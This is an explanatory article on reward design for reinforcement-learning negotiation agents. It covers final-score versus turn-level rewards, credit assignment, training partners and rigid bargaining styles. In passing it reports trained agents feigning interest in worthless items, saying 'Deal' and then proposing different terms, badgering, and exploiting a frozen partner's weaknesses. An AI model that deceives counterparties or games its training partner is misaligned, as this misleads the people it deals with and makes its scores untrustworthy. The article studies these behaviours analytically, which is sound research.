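# Reward design for negotiation agents: final-score rewards, turn-level rewards and rigid bargaining styles

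## How is a negotiation agent trained, and what can its reward measure?

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on someone's behalf. It exchanges messages and offers with a person or another program until they reach a deal or stop without one. Since 2017, much of the research on agents that bargain in ordinary language has relied on neural networks. These first learn to write plausible messages, then practise by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The simplest reward is the score of the final deal. Designers can also reward individual messages or change the scoring during the negotiation, and researchers disagree about how each choice affects the way an agent bargains.

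### Two tasks

Most of the experiments use a version of one of two games. The first comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory. Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to agree who gets what. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 over the whole pool. Every item has some value for at least one player and some items have value for both, so the players cannot both score 10. After ten turns they may stop without an agreement. Both score zero if they do, or if they report different divisions at the end.

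In the second game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one price. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid people to play the two roles using real Craigslist advertisements. Both players see the listing price, and the buyer also gets a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of it. In one dialogue, the seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery if the buyer lives nearby, and they settle on $225 with delivery. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a recent version with Amazon products, a private budget for the buyer, a private cost for the seller and a limit of six rounds.

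*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes the item game as integrative, or win-win, and the Craigslist game as distributive, or win-lose. When only the price is negotiated, each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language agents, describes this as dividing a fixed pie, whereas players negotiating several issues can enlarge the pie by trading concessions on issues they rank differently.

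### The vocabulary, on one small bargain

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, illustrate such a trade with three books, one hat and two balls. The agent values each book at 2, each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. Its partner values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. Here are a few ways the talk could end:

| Agent receives | Partner receives | Agent's points | Partner's points |
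|---|---|---|---|
| 3 books, 2 balls | hat | 10 | 6 |
| 3 books, 1 ball | hat, 1 ball | 8 | 8 |
| 3 books | hat, 2 balls | 6 | 10 |
| 2 books, hat, 1 ball | 1 book, 1 ball | 6 | 2 |
| nothing (no deal) | nothing (no deal) | 0 | 0 |

The division worth 6 and 2 is wasteful because both players would score 8 if the agent gave up the hat, which is worthless to it, and took the last book, which is worthless to the partner. Negotiation scholars call this logrolling, which means giving way on what one values little to gain on what one values more. After the swap, no further change can help one side without hurting the other, which makes the deal Pareto optimal. The first three divisions in the table are all Pareto optimal, though they split the points very differently between the two players, so a deal can avoid waste and still be lopsided.

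A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for the agent and usually better for its partner. An agent that first demands all the books and both balls, then gives up one ball, has conceded 2 points. Offering the hat is not a concession, even if the message sounds generous, because the hat is worth nothing to the agent.

A party's reservation value is the value of the worst deal it should accept, which depends on what it can get elsewhere, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). In the standard game the BATNA is worth zero, so any deal worth at least one point is better than a walk-away, a negotiation that ends without a deal. If the partner instead has an outside offer worth 7 points, it should refuse the first division, which leaves it 6, and walk away if the agent will not improve its offer.

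In the price game, the reservation value is a price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the zone of possible agreement as the interval from the lowest price the seller can accept to the highest the buyer can pay. For a bottle of cologne in the data that Liu and colleagues use, the seller's cost is $23.24 and the buyer's budget is $56, which leaves $32.76 of surplus to divide. Neither side knows how wide the zone is or whether it exists. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, the right result is no deal.

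### What the number at the end can count

A final-score reward is a single number given when the negotiation ends, computed from the deal or from the failure to reach one. The designer can still choose among many ways to compute it. He et al. tried three such rewards on the same task, and their dialogue about a television shows how much the rewards differ.

The first was utility, a linear function of the price. It is 1 for the buyer at the buyer's target, 1 for the seller at the listing price, and 0 for both at the midpoint, here $233.50. At $225 the buyer scores about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The second was fairness, which is higher when the gap between those two utilities is smaller, so $233.50 would have been the ideal price. The third was length, the number of utterances, which is higher for longer negotiations. None of the three counts the free delivery, though the buyer cared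 enough to ask for it. When an agent is trained on price alone, such terms affect its reward only if they move the price.

The value given to "no deal" matters just as much. He and colleagues set it at −1, the same score a buyer gets for paying the full listing price. A buyer trained on utility therefore has no incentive to walk away from any price up to the $275 listing price, whatever its target. Liu and colleagues instead reward the buyer with the amount it saves below its budget, divided by the gap between the budget and the seller's cost. Buying the cologne at cost scores 1, paying $30 scores about 0.79, and paying the whole $56 budget scores 0. No deal also scores 0. When the cost exceeds the budget, every completed purchase has a negative reward, so walking away is the best result. An offer above the budget, or a garbled message, ends the dialogue with a reward of −1. In both designs,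 the no-deal reward acts as a reservation value.

The reward can also depend on how long the negotiation takes. Jiang and colleagues multiply the final reward by 0.9 for every turn after the first, so a deal closed on turn three keeps 81 percent of its value and the same deal closed on turn six keeps 59 percent. This gives the agent a reason to settle early that doesn't depend on the partner.

### How the reward changes the agent

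In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives the probability of each thing the agent might write next in a given state. The state consists of the agent's private information and the dialogue so far. An episode is one complete negotiation, and the return is the total reward over the episode, optionally discounted. With a final-score reward, the agent receives only one reward per episode.

Training by policy gradient, the family of methods behind nearly all the experiments discussed here, goes as follows. The agent plays out a negotiation, choosing its words at random according to its current probabilities. The program compares the score with what the agent usually gets. If the score was better than usual, the program makes everything the agent wrote in that dialogue a little more probable in the same situations, and if it was worse, a little less. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE,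 the update is

θ ← θ + η · Σₜ (r − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, η is the step size, and r is the final score. The baseline b is a running average of earlier scores. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives action aₜ in state sₜ, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to shift the weights to raise that probability. The sum runs over the agent's own actions, which are single words in Lewis and colleagues' work.

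The term (r − b) roughly estimates the advantage, which is how much better the dialogue went than expected. If the agent averages 5 points and closes a deal worth 8, the advantage is +3, and it applies to every turn in the dialogue, including both clever offers and blunders. Lewis and colleagues weight actions near the end of the dialogue more heavily, by a factor of 0.95 per step, but this weighting depends only on an action's position. Deciding how much each turn contributed to the result is the problem of credit assignment.

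A running average also doesn't account for how hard each scenario is. An agent that gets 4 points in a nearly hopeless scenario may have bargained very well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that much recent work uses, addresses this by running the same scenario several times and comparing the dialogues' rewards. A dialogue's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In each training step, Liu and colleagues run eight parallel dialogues on each of 64 products, or 512 negotiations in all. Bergemann and colleagues chose GRPO because bargaining results depend so heavily on the scenario.

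In an invented group of eight dialogues, four end in deals with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and four end in walk-aways with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.3, so the best deal gets an advantage of roughly +1.9 and each walk-away about −0.8. The deal worth 0.2 gets a slightly negative advantage, so training makes it less likely even though it is better than no deal. If all eight dialogues end in walk-aways, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that product.

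### Learning to talk, and someone to talk to

Reinforcement learning works poorly on an agent that cannot yet hold a conversation, since random words almost never produce a deal. Training therefore usually starts with imitation, called supervised pre-training. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people on a crowdwork site and trained a network to predict, word by word, what the human players wrote. The resulting agent bargains roughly like the average person in the data, including that person's mistakes. Today's large language models are already fluent, and Liu and colleagues go straight to reinforcement learning with no example negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues keep an imitation stage but use synthetic dialogues instead of human ones.

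The agent also needs a partner for thousands of practice negotiations, and people are too slow and expensive. Lewis and colleagues used their own imitation model as the partner and froze it so that only the agent learned, because they had found that when both models were updated, their language drifted away from human language. As a further safeguard, they added one round of imitation training after every four reinforcement updates. Frozen partners are still common. In Liu and colleagues' training, the seller is an untrained copy of the same language model as the buyer. A program intercepts the seller's reply if it breaches the seller's cost limit, so that the buyer cannot profit from the seller's mistakes.

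To the learner, a frozen partner is part of the environment, like the rules of the game. The score therefore measures how well the agent does against this partner, including how well it exploits the partner's particular weaknesses. A strategy that earns a high reward in training may not work well against anyone else.

### When the reward arrives, and whether its rule changes

Designing a reward for a negotiation agent involves two separate choices: when to give the reward and how to score it. The agent can receive a single reward at the end or a turn-level reward for each message or offer. A static scoring rule gives the same deal or offer the same score whatever came before it, while a dynamic rule lets the score depend on the turn or on how the partner has behaved. Papers on negotiation agents often merge the two choices by contrasting "static, final" rewards with "dynamic, turn-level"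 ones, but there are four combinations, shown here with invented examples from the books-and-balls game.

| | Static rule | Dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid at the end** | The agent receives its own points from the deal, and 0 for no deal. | The agent receives its own points if the partner never conceded, and the average of both players' points if the partner did. |
| **Paid at each turn** | Every message that asks what the partner wants earns half a point. | Each offer earns a weighted sum of both players' points, and the weight on the partner's points rises after each concession by the partner. |

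People tend to forget that a dynamic rule can be combined with a reward given only at the end of the negotiation. This combination doesn't judge individual messages, but it gives the agent a reason to treat a generous partner and a stubborn one differently. The static turn-level rule gives feedback every turn, but an agent could collect the reward by asking the same question each time without ever using the answer.

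If researchers replace a static final-score reward with a dynamic turn-level reward and the agent improves, the improvement could come from the earlier feedback, the changing reward rule, or both. Researchers cannot tell which from that comparison alone.

### What counts as rigid

An agent has a rigid style when its offers hardly depend on what its partner does. People easily confuse this with being tough. If a rigid agent negotiates twice from the same starting point, once with a partner who gives up a ball on the second turn and once with a partner who gives up nothing, it makes roughly the same sequence of offers both times.

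By this definition an agent that demands 10 points on every turn against every partner is rigid. So is a soft one that drops its demand by 2 points each turn regardless of the replies, although its partners would probably find it accommodating. An agent that holds out against a partner who is giving way, and moves when it meets real resistance, may be aggressive, but it is responding. Wording does not count either way. An agent can answer every message with fresh and attentive sentences while its numbers follow a fixed schedule. (Researchers have several ways to measure this dependence, and they do not always agree.)

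The University of Southern California paper *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that recomputes its offer at every turn. It asserts that static rewards based on final scores reinforce rigid negotiation styles. This claim concerns one of the four combinations of timing and rule. A fair test would change the timing or the rule while keeping the training partner, the value of no deal and the learning method the same.

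## What happened when dialogue agents were first trained on the final score?

People have complained that final-score rewards make agents stubborn since the method was first used. When Lewis and colleagues introduced the books-and-balls game in 2017, they reported that agents trained on the score kept repeating the same demand, and that some people gave up and left with nothing. They attributed this to the partner the agents had practised against rather than to the reward.

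Zhan and colleagues credit English and Heeman (2005) with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning in negotiation dialogue twelve years earlier, in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*. They trained two programs at once to agree on furniture for a room, using a single score at the end that credited every move equally. Even at one of the best settings, only 63 percent of the trained pairs reached the top level of performance. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014), in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*, connect this to the learning method, which is poorly suited to a partner that keeps changing. Freezing the partner avoids that problem, but Lewis and colleagues found that it creates another.

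### From imitation to the final score

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 human dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios, and held back 252 of the scenarios for testing. The people reached a deal 80 percent of the time and averaged 6.0 points. The network trained to imitate them compromised too readily, partly because it favored the most probable wording. There are few ways to write "deal" and many ways to write a counter-offer, so accepting is often the more probable reply even when a counter-offer would earn more.

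To make the agent care about points, Lewis and colleagues had it play 4,086 practice negotiations against a frozen copy of the imitation model. After each one, every word the agent had written received a credit:

R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

The bracketed term is the final score minus the running average, μ. It is multiplied by γ, which is 0.95, once for every word between xₜ and the end of the dialogue at T. If the agent has been averaging 5.5 points and closes a deal worth 8 in 50 words, about the average length of the human dialogues, the last word gets a credit of 2.5 and the first gets about 0.2. If the talks fail and the agent scores 0, the last word gets −5.5 and the first about −0.4. The opening demand therefore gets little credit or blame, even though it may have decided the outcome.

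Lewis and colleagues also used the score without training the network further, in a method they call dialogue rollouts. Before each message, the program drafts 10 candidates. For each draft, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines itself, and averages the agent's final scores. It marks down endings where the two sides might record different divisions, since a mismatch scores zero. It then sends the draft with the best average. Rollouts still depend on a simulated partner, in this case one generated by the agent's own network.

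### What the average scores hide

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents against the frozen imitation model and against people who believed they were bargaining with another person. In each pair of scores below, the agent's score comes first.

| Agent | Score against frozen partner | Deals with frozen partner | Score against people, all dialogues | Score against people, deals only | Deals with people |
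|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, the agent scored about the same as its frozen partner. Afterward, it beat that partner 7.1 to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3, less than the imitation model it started from had scored.

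The two ways of averaging lead to different conclusions because one counts failed talks as zero and the other leaves them out. The first average is roughly the second multiplied by the share of talks that ended in a deal. For the agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is 6.4 times 0.673, or 4.3. According to the paper's introduction, agents trained this way outperform their imitation counterparts in negotiations with humans. For reinforcement learning alone, this holds only when failed talks are left out, and then by 0.2 points. Even that gain could be misleading, because if talks tend to fail in the scenarios where the two sides' interests clash most, leaving them out raises the average without the agent bargaining any better.

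The agent with both methods was the most lopsided. Its deals were excellent, averaging 8.0 points each, but it closed only 57.2 percent of its talks and needed about 59 percent to match the imitation agent overall. Lewis and colleagues wrote on Facebook's engineering blog that this agent "matched" human negotiators because it got the better deal about as often as the worse one. It outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but both averages were below the 6.0 points that people averaged when bargaining with each other.

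These results don't show that pursuing the final score must backfire with people. The agent that used only rollouts also pursued it, and earned 5.2 points against people, the most of the four agents. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) reports 1,415 new dialogues with people, in which a word-by-word agent similar to the original scored 6.01 after reinforcement learning and 5.30 without it. But the paper gives no agreement rates for these agents and doesn't explain how failed talks count towards the averages, so it is hard to tell whether the earlier result really reversed.

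### How the agents bargained

The agent with both methods averaged 7.2 turns in its dialogues with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. Lewis and colleagues describe the score-driven agents as tending to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. In their example, the agent values a book at 6, a hat at 4 and three balls at nothing. It asks for the book and the hat. The person refuses and offers everything except the book. The agent repeats its demand, the person settles for the balls, and the agent scores 10 to the person's 6.

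This is an odd example of stubbornness as a fault, because the division the agent stuck to was better for both sides. The person's counter-proposal would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. Holding firm is sometimes correct, and one transcript is not enough to tell whether the agent did so because its offer was good or because it always holds firm.

In another of the paper's examples, the agent gives way. It first claims items worth 9 points, then 8, and finally accepts 7 when the person holds out for all the books. The agent seems to be responding to its partner here, but Lewis and colleagues did not measure how much the agent's offers depended on what the other side did. Their results show that these agents were tough and often repetitive, but not whether they were rigid in the strict sense.

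Yarats and Lewis later measured the repetition, which they call an "extortion tactic". With the earlier training method, 12 percent of dialogues contained the same message more than once. They then used the reward to adjust only the part of the network that chooses what to say, leaving unchanged the part that turns the choice into words, and the figure fell to 1 percent. Both versions trained on the final score, so the reward alone did not determine how often the agent repeated itself. The count covers only identical messages, so it would not include a demand that the agent reworded each time.

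The agents' feigned interest in items they did not value attracted the most attention. In one dialogue, the agent values two hats at 5 points each and everything else at zero. It first offers the person the ball in return for all the books and hats. When the person objects, it gives up the books, asks for just the hats, and collects the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They found numerous such cases but do not report a rate. The transcript fits equally well with an agent that has no plan to mislead, because one that opens by asking for nearly everything will often have something worthless to hand back later.

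### The partner that never walked out

Lewis and colleagues explain the failed talks by saying that people often preferred zero points to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and that the frozen, simulated partner did not capture this. The agreement rates are consistent with their explanation. As the agents became more demanding, from imitation through reinforcement learning to the combination of both methods, the simulated partner's agreement rate rose from 87.9 to 94.4 percent, while people's fell from 76.5 to 57.2 percent. Failed talks scored zero, but being more demanding did not make them more likely with this partner.

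The agent with both methods also exploited other weaknesses in its partner. It sometimes opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed something different. Lewis and colleagues suspect this worked because such messages usually come at the end of a negotiation in the human data, when the other side rarely keeps bargaining. Real people found the tactic frustrating.

The pay may have made people more willing to walk away without a deal. Lewis and colleagues paid workers 15 cents per dialogue when collecting their data, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. If the tests paid on the same terms, a person who refused a 6-point deal and walked away scored zero but lost no money, because only a maximal score earned the bonus.

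### A partner that learns to refuse

*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the partner was at fault. (Minae Kwon, the lead author, is not the Kwon of *ASTRA*.) It kept the game and the credit formula but replaced free text with five coded moves: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. It also deliberately used poor starting data, taking only human dialogues in which fewer than half the moves were distinct. These dialogues were short and full of agreement.

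An agent that imitated this data was passive and let its partner take most of the points. Reinforcement learning against a frozen imitation partner made the agent aggressive. It beat its partner by the largest margin, but it reached the fewest deals and had the smallest share of Pareto-optimal ones. Kwon and colleagues call this behaviour "badgering". In one dialogue, the agent opens with a claim worth 7 points, then repeatedly demands the entire pool, worth 10, until the talks fail and both sides score zero. When the researchers alternated reinforcement learning with imitation, the agent became too compromising again, although its reward was the same.

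Kwon and colleagues' remedy was to keep training the agent on its final score while also improving its partner. Their program picked out the negotiations in which the partner's model rated the agent's moves least probable. An "expert" took over the partner's side of these negotiations and finished them, and the partner then retrained on the results. A partner trained without examples of badgering may give in to it, but training on the expert's replies can teach it to disagree or end the talks. The expert was another imitation model, trained on the full set of human dialogues from 2017, though the researchers hope to use people eventually.

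The agent with the improving partner kept a high margin and reached more deals, and more Pareto-optimal deals, than the agent trained with plain reinforcement learning. The pattern held when 101 people bargained with the agents, although the people outscored every agent on average, including the expert. Participants favoured the agent with the improving partner and the one that alternated reinforcement learning with imitation when asked which they would want to represent them, even though plain reinforcement learning had won a better margin than the alternating agent.

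Kwon and colleagues also tried changing the reward while keeping the partner frozen, adding a bonus to the final score whenever the deal was Pareto optimal. Agreement went up, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals went down, perhaps because an all-or-nothing bonus gives the agent too little to learn from. In this study, improving the partner helped more than changing the reward. That doesn't settle whether the final score alone is the better reward, because they tried only one kind of bonus and the improving partner used richer human data than the frozen one.

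A further run suggests that the reward alone does not produce aggression. When both the agent and its partner started from random weights instead of weights learned by imitation, plain reinforcement learning hardly changed the agent. It kept making offers that were bad for itself, which its partner readily accepted.

### The same score with a language model

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the same game but started from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, they had two copies of the model play 500 games, trained it on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Each player's reward was still its own final score, but its partner now changed along with it.

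The untrained model reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in only 6.8 percent of games and averaged 0.4 points. After training, it agreed with its copy 96.4 percent of the time and with people 76.5 percent of the time, and its score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Nearly all of that gain came from closing more deals, since scores against people did not rise with training once Liao and colleagues excluded the failed talks. The dialogues also became shorter, whereas those of the 2017 agent had become longer.

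Agents trained with the same scoring rule bargained hard in 2017 and settled quickly in 2024. The difference makes sense given how each agent performed before this training. The 2024 agent started with an average score of 0.4, so almost any deal was a success, and reaching one was the fastest way to improve. The 2017 agent already reached a deal in 88 percent of its practice talks, so it had little to gain except by asking for more. The two studies also used different learning methods and different incentives for people. Liao and colleagues paid their participants 20 cents per point.

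Their model also became more truthful. The share of messages with false claims about values, impossible offers or contradictions fell from 27 to 6 percent. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception reported in 2017. However, their count would miss feigned interest, because asking for an item worth nothing to the agent fits none of these categories.

The 2017 training method is still in use. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes sellers trained against frozen language models playing the buyer, with a reward given only at the end. The reward now includes a fixed penalty for no deal. The buyer's instructions state that any deal above its reservation value is better than no deal, so a buyer that follows them will not walk out on a stubborn seller the way people did in 2017.

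## Why might a reward paid only at the end produce a fixed style?

In one sentence of the introduction to *ASTRA*, Kwon and colleagues claim that final-score rewards make negotiation styles rigid and that this hinders "consistent performance across diverse opponents". They do not explain how this happens, and their experiments cannot isolate the effect. Their own agent is a prompted language model with an optimisation program attached, and they did not train it on any reward. The agent they trained on the final score uses a different, older language model, so the two agents differ in much more than the reward.

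A final-score reward could produce a fixed style because a fixed style earns the most points, or because training fails to find a flexible style that would earn more. The score would be at fault only in the first case. Research on language agents suggests several ways training can fail to find the better style, and each leaves different evidence.

### One score for every turn

Suppose an agent speaks three times in a negotiation. It opens with an ambitious but sensible offer. On its second turn it ignores a useful question from its partner and repeats its demand. On its third it proposes a trade that suits both sides, and the partner accepts. The agent scores 7 and has been averaging 5. With the credit formula from 2017, but with the discount of 0.95 applied once per turn instead of once per word to keep the numbers simple, the credits are:

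- third turn: 7 − 5 = 2.0
- second turn: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9
- first turn: 0.95² × 2 ≈ 1.8

Training makes all three turns more probable. The blunder even gets slightly more credit than the good opening, because it came later.

*TRACE* (2026) describes the same limitation in agents that use software tools. Comparing several dialogues from the same scenario, as GRPO does, only partly helps. *RTPO* (2026) points out that runs that start alike can be in very different states a few turns later. By the third turn, one partner may have offered the hats while another has refused to concede, so a difference in final scores reflects the partner's behavior as well as the agent's.

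These errors are noise, so they average out over enough dialogues. If repeating the demand lowers the score on average, training will eventually make the repetition less probable, but this may take a lot of dialogues. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes giving every step the same credit as simple and robust but slow to reach the early steps that matter.

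Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, worked out how much data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for a run. Their method finds step-by-step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then feeds them to any algorithm that needs a reward for each step. When the learner uses these estimates to judge how good a policy is, its error is at most on the order of

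H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes eight times as many runs for the same guarantee, a large but not prohibitive increase. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the total rewards.

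The remaining term, C, measures coverage. To compute it, compare how often the policy being judged makes a given move in a given situation with how often the recorded runs contain that move in that situation. C is the largest such ratio. If the recorded negotiations never include a concession after a refusal, C is infinite for any policy that would make one, and the guarantee no longer holds. This may be a bigger problem for a negotiation agent than the number of turns, because its partner determines which situations it meets.

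Dividing the credit unevenly among turns can also lower performance. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on simulated shop requests. In each trial, they collected one batch of conversations and used it to update the same model in several ways. The untrained model scored 0.522 on a graded measure of task completion. Spreading the final credit evenly over all turns raised the score to 0.563. Concentrating the credit on selected turns lowered it to about 0.51, whether they chose turns that showed progress or picked turns at random.

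Zhou and colleagues explain that success took a chain of five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer and the order, but in 98 percent of runs the only visible progress came on a single turn, when the agent changed the shop's database. Concentrating credit on that turn left out the lookups. Bargaining may well have a similar structure, since holding out on turn two can bring the partner's concession on turn four. But their study looked at single training updates on tasks without an opponent, so its result is mainly a warning about how to divide credit.

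If agents become rigid because the final reward doesn't separate good turns from bad ones, the rigidity should shrink with more practice dialogues and grow with longer negotiations, and changing the partner should make little difference. This mechanism doesn't favour toughness, since an agent that scores well despite a needless concession will learn to concede needlessly. It can explain why pointless habits such as repeating messages survive, but it doesn't explain well why an agent would consistently take a hard line.

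### A partner that never makes stubbornness costly

A hard line is easier to explain by looking at the partner. Suppose soft partners accept a demand of 8 points at once. Tough partners refuse it but will accept 5, and if the agent demands 8 again, they walk away and the agent scores 0. If a share p of partners is tough, an agent that always demands 8 earns 8(1 − p) on average, and one that always demands 5 earns 5. An agent that opens at 8 and drops to 5 when refused earns an average of 8(1 − p) + 5p.

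| Policy | No tough partners (p = 0) | One in ten tough (p = 0.1) | Half tough (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 8 | 8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Always demand 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Open at 8, drop to 5 if refused | 8 | 7.7 | 6.5 |

The policy that gives way when refused always comes first or ties for first. It leads the stubborn policy by 5p, which is zero when every partner is soft, so in that case the score gives no reason to prefer either policy. Soft partners also never refuse, so the agent never practises responding to a refusal. Its response when a person finally refuses will depend on habits left over from imitation and on side effects of the rest of its training. A heavier penalty for failing to reach a deal would not change this, because every negotiation with a soft partner ends in a deal.

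Training with rare refusals is not much better than training with none. If 1 percent of partners were tough, an agent with 4,086 practice negotiations, the number used in 2017, would meet about 41 refusals. If it conceded after one refusal in twenty, it would see a concession succeed about twice.

The example also shows how the same reward can produce opposite styles, depending on the training partners. If an agent can only hold a fixed demand, demanding 8 is better when fewer than 37.5 percent of partners are tough, and demanding 5 is better when more are. The agent would therefore look aggressive after training with few tough partners and timid after training with many.

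The best policy in the table could still be rigid. An agent that follows a fixed schedule, demanding 8 and then 5, would earn the same because the talk ends as soon as a partner accepts. For responsiveness to raise the score, the designer must include partners that differ in ways the agent can detect. Suppose a third kind of partner bluffs: it refuses 8 once, accepts if the agent repeats it, and words its refusal differently from a tough partner. With equal numbers of all three kinds, always demanding 8 earns 5.3 on average and the fixed schedule earns 6. An agent that uses the wording of the refusal to decide whether to repeat 8 or drop to 5 earns 7.

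Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that no single policy is best against every opponent in one negotiation, whether in a price game or a resource-trading game. For any policy, there is an opponent against which it earns only a tiny fraction of what was possible. For example, the opponent might give way only to one particular message, which the agent hardly ever sends. They also tried seven instructions on language models, including "cunning", "desperate" and tit-for-tat, and none was consistently the best. An agent that trains against one partner learns a good reply to that partner, and the final score contains no information about other partners.

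The clearest evidence that varied partners produce responsiveness comes from a simpler game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

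Agents trained this way learned to infer their opponent's strategy during a game and adjust to it, and they ended up cooperating with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the opponents with fixed strategies, or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents settled into mutual defection. The payoffs were the same in every version, and the agents received them after every round. Rewards after every round therefore did not make the agents adapt unless they also faced varied opponents whose strategies they had to infer.

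An agent that adapts to its opponent can also be exploited. When the researchers froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it and took the larger share of the points. If this carries over to bargaining, practicing against a partner that always adjusts could teach an agent to take a hard line.

Lewis and colleagues blamed the failed talks of 2017 on a simulated partner that did not walk out as people did, which resembles the case in the first column of the table. Bergemann and colleagues see a similar risk in their own price negotiations, where training against one fixed opponent could teach the agent tricks that work only on that opponent. They suggest training against a population of different models or earlier versions of the agent. If the partner is the main cause of rigidity, changing the partner should change the agent's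 style even when the reward stays the same, and the agent should be most stubborn where its training partner was most tolerant.

### Training that narrows to a few winning patterns

Even varied partners cannot help an agent that has stopped trying different moves. An agent trained with policy gradients learns only from the moves it makes. When a move works, it becomes more probable, so the agent makes it more often and collects more evidence about it, while trying the alternatives too rarely to test them.

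*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) measured this narrowing in two language models trained on mathematics questions, with a reward only for a correct final answer. It compared the answers the models gave during training with those the untrained models gave when sampled equally often. The models in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained models did. They also gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had never solved.

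That last result is surprising because when every attempt at a question is wrong, all the attempts get the same reward, so the question doesn't directly push the model toward any answer. Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. Similarly, a negotiation agent could get into the habit of making a certain demand with soft partners and then carry it over to tough ones, with whom it has never worked.

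One remedy keeps the reward at the end and adds a bonus of √(1/N), where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to that question. This simple bonus helped during training but did not reliably help on new questions. Another version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until the model has given an answer four times and negative after that. This version, and one that penalises repeated answers within a batch, improved both accuracy and variety.

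Something similar might work in the books-and-balls game, since three books, one hat and two balls can be divided in only 24 ways. A bonus for unusual deals would keep an agent trying different demands, but it would not by itself teach the agent when to make each one.

Narrowing also occurs in agents that act over several turns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models on puzzles, a navigation game and online shopping. In a simple betting task, the models' reasoning was varied at first but later became a repeated template, which the researchers call an "Echo Trap". In a box-pushing puzzle, the average length of the written reasoning fell from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 training steps. The spread of rewards across repeated attempts at the same task often dropped before performance did. In one navigation run, the spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average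 reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks whose results varied most prevented that collapse.

Wang and colleagues suspected that sparse, delayed rewards were partly responsible, because such rewards don't distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. They called for finer-grained rewards that take the reasoning into account. A follow-up by several of the same researchers emphasized a different cause more.

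Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a failure close to rigidity in bargaining. A model's reasoning can vary from one attempt to the next and still be much the same whatever the problem. They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

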